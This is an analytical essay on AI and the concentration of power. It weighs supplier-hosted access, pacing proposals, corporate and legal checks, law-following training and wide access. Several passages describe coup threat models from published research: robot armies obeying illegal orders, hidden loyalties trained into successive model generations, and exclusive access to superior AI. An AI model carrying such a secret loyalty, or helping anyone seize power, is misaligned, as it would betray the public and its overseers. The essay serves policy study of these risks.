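Giving customers access to an AI model on the supplier's server resembles Russia's arrangement with Iran's Bushehr reactor, in which Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back once it is spent. The difference is that Iran cannot turn the electricity it gets into a bomb, whereas a repressive ministry can use the model's answers directly for coercion.

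Server access is still the safest of the three offers. A narrower product, such as a service that fills in tax forms and rejects every other request, would be even safer, but the government would lose most of what makes a general-purpose model useful.

A supplier that can switch off the service also has power over the customer's hospitals. A government can use that power by giving the supplier orders, as the United States did in June 2026 when it told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models. Keeping AI on a trusted company's servers therefore protects people from the customer only by making them depend on the company and its government.

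### How the holder could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen if the danger comes from whoever controls the AI. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. In 1973, for example, the American attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. An AI system that replaced such people might obey.

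An army could replace its soldiers with robots openly. In one scenario, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to buy them. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that soldiers might have refused.

The head of an AI company could also have its AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. An army that eventually bought those models would be relying on systems that served someone else. Davidson and colleagues accept that this would have been very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, because it would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might report it. They expect this to become easier as AI takes over that work.

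The third danger they describe is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials have far better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking and designing weapons. They estimate how large such a workforce might be by dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain:

copies = (chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use) / operations per second of a brain

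One estimate assumes that the largest AI company in 2030 will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and will use 40 percent of that capacity, or roughly 10²³ operations a second in total. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Even this wide range assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

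Davidson and colleagues stress that these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and they make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. No army has replaced its soldiers with robots, but exclusive access to powerful AI is a nearer prospect. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause may be wise, but it widens the gap between the models a company's staff can use and those available to everyone else.

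### The precedent of electricity and computers

Nobody separated the civilian uses of electricity or computers from the coercive ones. The same power stations supplied hospitals and arms factories, and secret police forces kept their files on ordinary computers. Many countries nevertheless kept their courts, elections and free press.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, place AI in this line of general-purpose technologies. They accept that civilian and harmful uses cannot be separated inside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is marketing a product or stealing passwords. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can misuse. But they do not conclude that AI will overwhelm existing institutions, because defenders can filter emails, repair software and train staff, as they already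 do against human attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. New methods become useful only after companies turn them into products and organisations learn to work differently. American factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and production lines. As AI spreads, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise it and withdraw systems that fail.

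One reply, based on Davidson and colleagues' argument, is that electricity and computers left the main human check on dictators in place, because dictators still needed clerks, police officers and soldiers. A state that wants to repress people can also adopt AI faster than an economy can, because raising productivity across a country means changing thousands of workplaces, while a ministry that already collects messages needs to connect only one system.

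Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI too unreliable to do tax returns is unlikely to run an army, and that most organisations will want people in charge. But their analysis leaves out military AI, which Davidson and colleagues see as the most direct route to a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor also count concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among AI's serious risks, so the two groups disagree mostly about how quickly AI could replace people and what governments should do in the meantime.

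"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. This result weakens the paper's claim that human performance is near the limit in such fields, though it does not refute its argument about slow adoption.

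Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since added an explicit condition to the theory, calling it correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

Electricity and computers are a good precedent for AI that people operate in countries where courts and elections already work. They are a less reassuring precedent elsewhere, since dictatorships used radio, telephones and computers to strengthen their hold on power. They are a weak precedent for AI that replaces soldiers and officials, because no earlier technology replaced them.

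### Slowing how capable AI becomes

If nobody can separate AI's civilian uses from its coercive ones, governments could limit its total capability. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to slow down so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he published principles for a law.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving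 itself without human involvement. It might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors. A broader rule would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold.

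At best, such limits would work without anyone having to know what a model's users intend. They would restrain hackers, ministries and the developers themselves, and give software companies time to repair flaws. In a small example, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its own systems.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but that the many firms making small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.02 percent of a company's $100 billion revenue but 40 percent of a company's $50 million revenue.

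A law could exempt small developers, and Amodei's principles concern frontier models. An exemption would answer much of the complaint about cost, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter. A law that exempts more firms would cover fewer of those models.

Karpf (2026) objects instead, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk. Karpf's objection still applies to a law that companies help to write, since slowing every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position.

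Other critics think the proposals do far too little. Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

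In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei therefore proposes combining slower development at home with controls on chip exports to China, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection for model weights. The last three measures would close the three channels in the example of the repressive government. Closing them would keep coercive tools from China's police and army, but it would also keep computing power from its hospitals.

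Pacing also leaves a gap in containing domestic power. The tests Amodei proposes would cover dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A model that helped a government watch its own citizens could pass all of them. The power to block a release would also give officials leverage over companies that had displeased them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a real concern. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

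Congress had passed no such law by early December, though the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that they would try to regulate AI and that the Trump administration would veto the legislation.

### Checks on whoever holds the model

A society can restrain the people who control a powerful model without eliminating the model. Courts can overrule a minister, legislatures can withhold funding and demand records, and a company's board can dismiss its chief executive. These checks don't require a technical way to separate civilian from coercive uses, and they can reach decisions that no filter can detect. Anthropic showed in the San Francisco court that a company could refuse its own government and win, although it then lost in Washington.

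Boards matter most for how a company uses its own models. According to an October 2026 Fortune article on Anthropic's stock market filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less to gain from a profitable but dangerous contract. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

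The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to sell surveillance tools. It protects the company less from the founders, whom public shareholders cannot outvote. The trust is the main internal check on the founders, and its powers have no end date but can be amended. The trust also cannot protect Anthropic from a government that orders it to supply a model.

A board also has to know what is happening inside the company. Davidson and colleagues warn that a chief executive could demand a model without safeguards or monitoring, citing productivity or legal risk. They recommend security that senior executives cannot override, and disclosure of how a company uses its compute. Evaluators inside the company could help if their job included looking for misuse by its leaders. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

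Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want legislatures to employ people who understand the technology. These measures work best if they are in place before a crisis, because a leader who already controls the courts and the army can ignore a committee's request for records.

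### Banning acts whatever the tool

A law against reading citizens' messages without a warrant applies equally to officers who use clerks, a commercial model or a downloaded one. Legislators do not have to decide which models are dangerous, and the law does not go out of date when a new model appears. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour for similar reasons in arms control. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

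Existing bans may need to become stricter, because some legal practices were tolerable only while they took a lot of work. An agency that buys millions of location records can do limited harm if analysts have to examine them one by one, but with a cheap AI model it can follow everyone in the data. A legislature could forbid agencies to profile people's political views, whatever the source of the information, and require them to keep records of their requests to AI systems for a court to inspect.

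Laws against coercive uses of AI are usually enforced after someone discovers a violation. They can deter a company or an official who expects a trial. They do much less to deter a secret service that hides its records or a government that appoints the prosecutors. When a violation crosses borders, there may be no court to hear the case, so other states have to rely on sanctions or retaliation.

### Training models to refuse illegal orders

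Developers could try to build AI systems that can refuse orders, as soldiers and officials can. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. An agent would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law even if its owner ordered it to. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar rule, and want the systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties.

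Developers have adopted parts of this idea. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026, tells its models to serve what people value within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

If AI systems were successfully trained to refuse to help anyone seize power, a would-be dictator could not get around uncooperative officials by replacing them with AI, because the AI would refuse too. The training would also protect against an AI company's own leaders, provided they could not secretly train a version that complied.

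The law can be unclear or unjust. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and the model would have to choose between them. In a country where criticising the government is a crime, a model that strictly followed local law could help the police find critics. Davidson and colleagues point out that models also lack context and are easy to mislead. For example, an official could falsely tell a model that parliament had approved an emergency decree.

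Training may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reported that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Developers cannot safely use a real coup for training, so they would have to trust that training on other cases carried over.

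Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, even if its refusals were reliable before. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. A government can also press a supplier to remove refusals, and the Washington appeals court's ruling strengthens the Pentagon's ability to do so. A refusal to break the law is easier to defend, but officials who want something illegal done will usually claim that it is lawful.

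### Wide access and rival holders

If many people and institutions have strong AI, no single holder can easily overpower the rest. Davidson and colleagues argue that a small group would find it hard to take over a country in which everyone had the same capabilities, because different groups could keep one another in check. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are more sceptical about AI, reach a similar conclusion. They favour competition, open models and several regulators rather than one, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure.

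The two groups differ on how widely to share access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open-weight releases. Davidson and colleagues mainly want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions. For example, a legislature's auditors could use a company's best model to look for hidden loyalties in the systems the company sells to the army, without giving the public access to the model's hacking capabilities.

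Competition may not last without help. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and they worry that a government might merge the remaining projects into one. They also acknowledge contrary evidence. In one dataset, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty did after that. Falling compute requirements also often let smaller groups catch up within a year or two.

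Wide access to AI also spreads hacking tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can test their own systems before an attacker does. That is plausible for a large company with staff to fix the flaws, but less so for a small water utility running old equipment.

Equal access to a model does not make people equally powerful. A journalist and an interior ministry might use the same model, but only the ministry has police files and officers. Wide access therefore helps rival companies, parties or branches of government check one another more than it helps a citizen check a police state.

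Spreading AI also works against pacing, because nobody can slow down a model that thousands of people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor think this conflict is unavoidable, because controlling a superintelligence would require central authority over AI, while preventing people from using AI to dominate others requires spreading it. They would start with measures that help in either case, such as stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.
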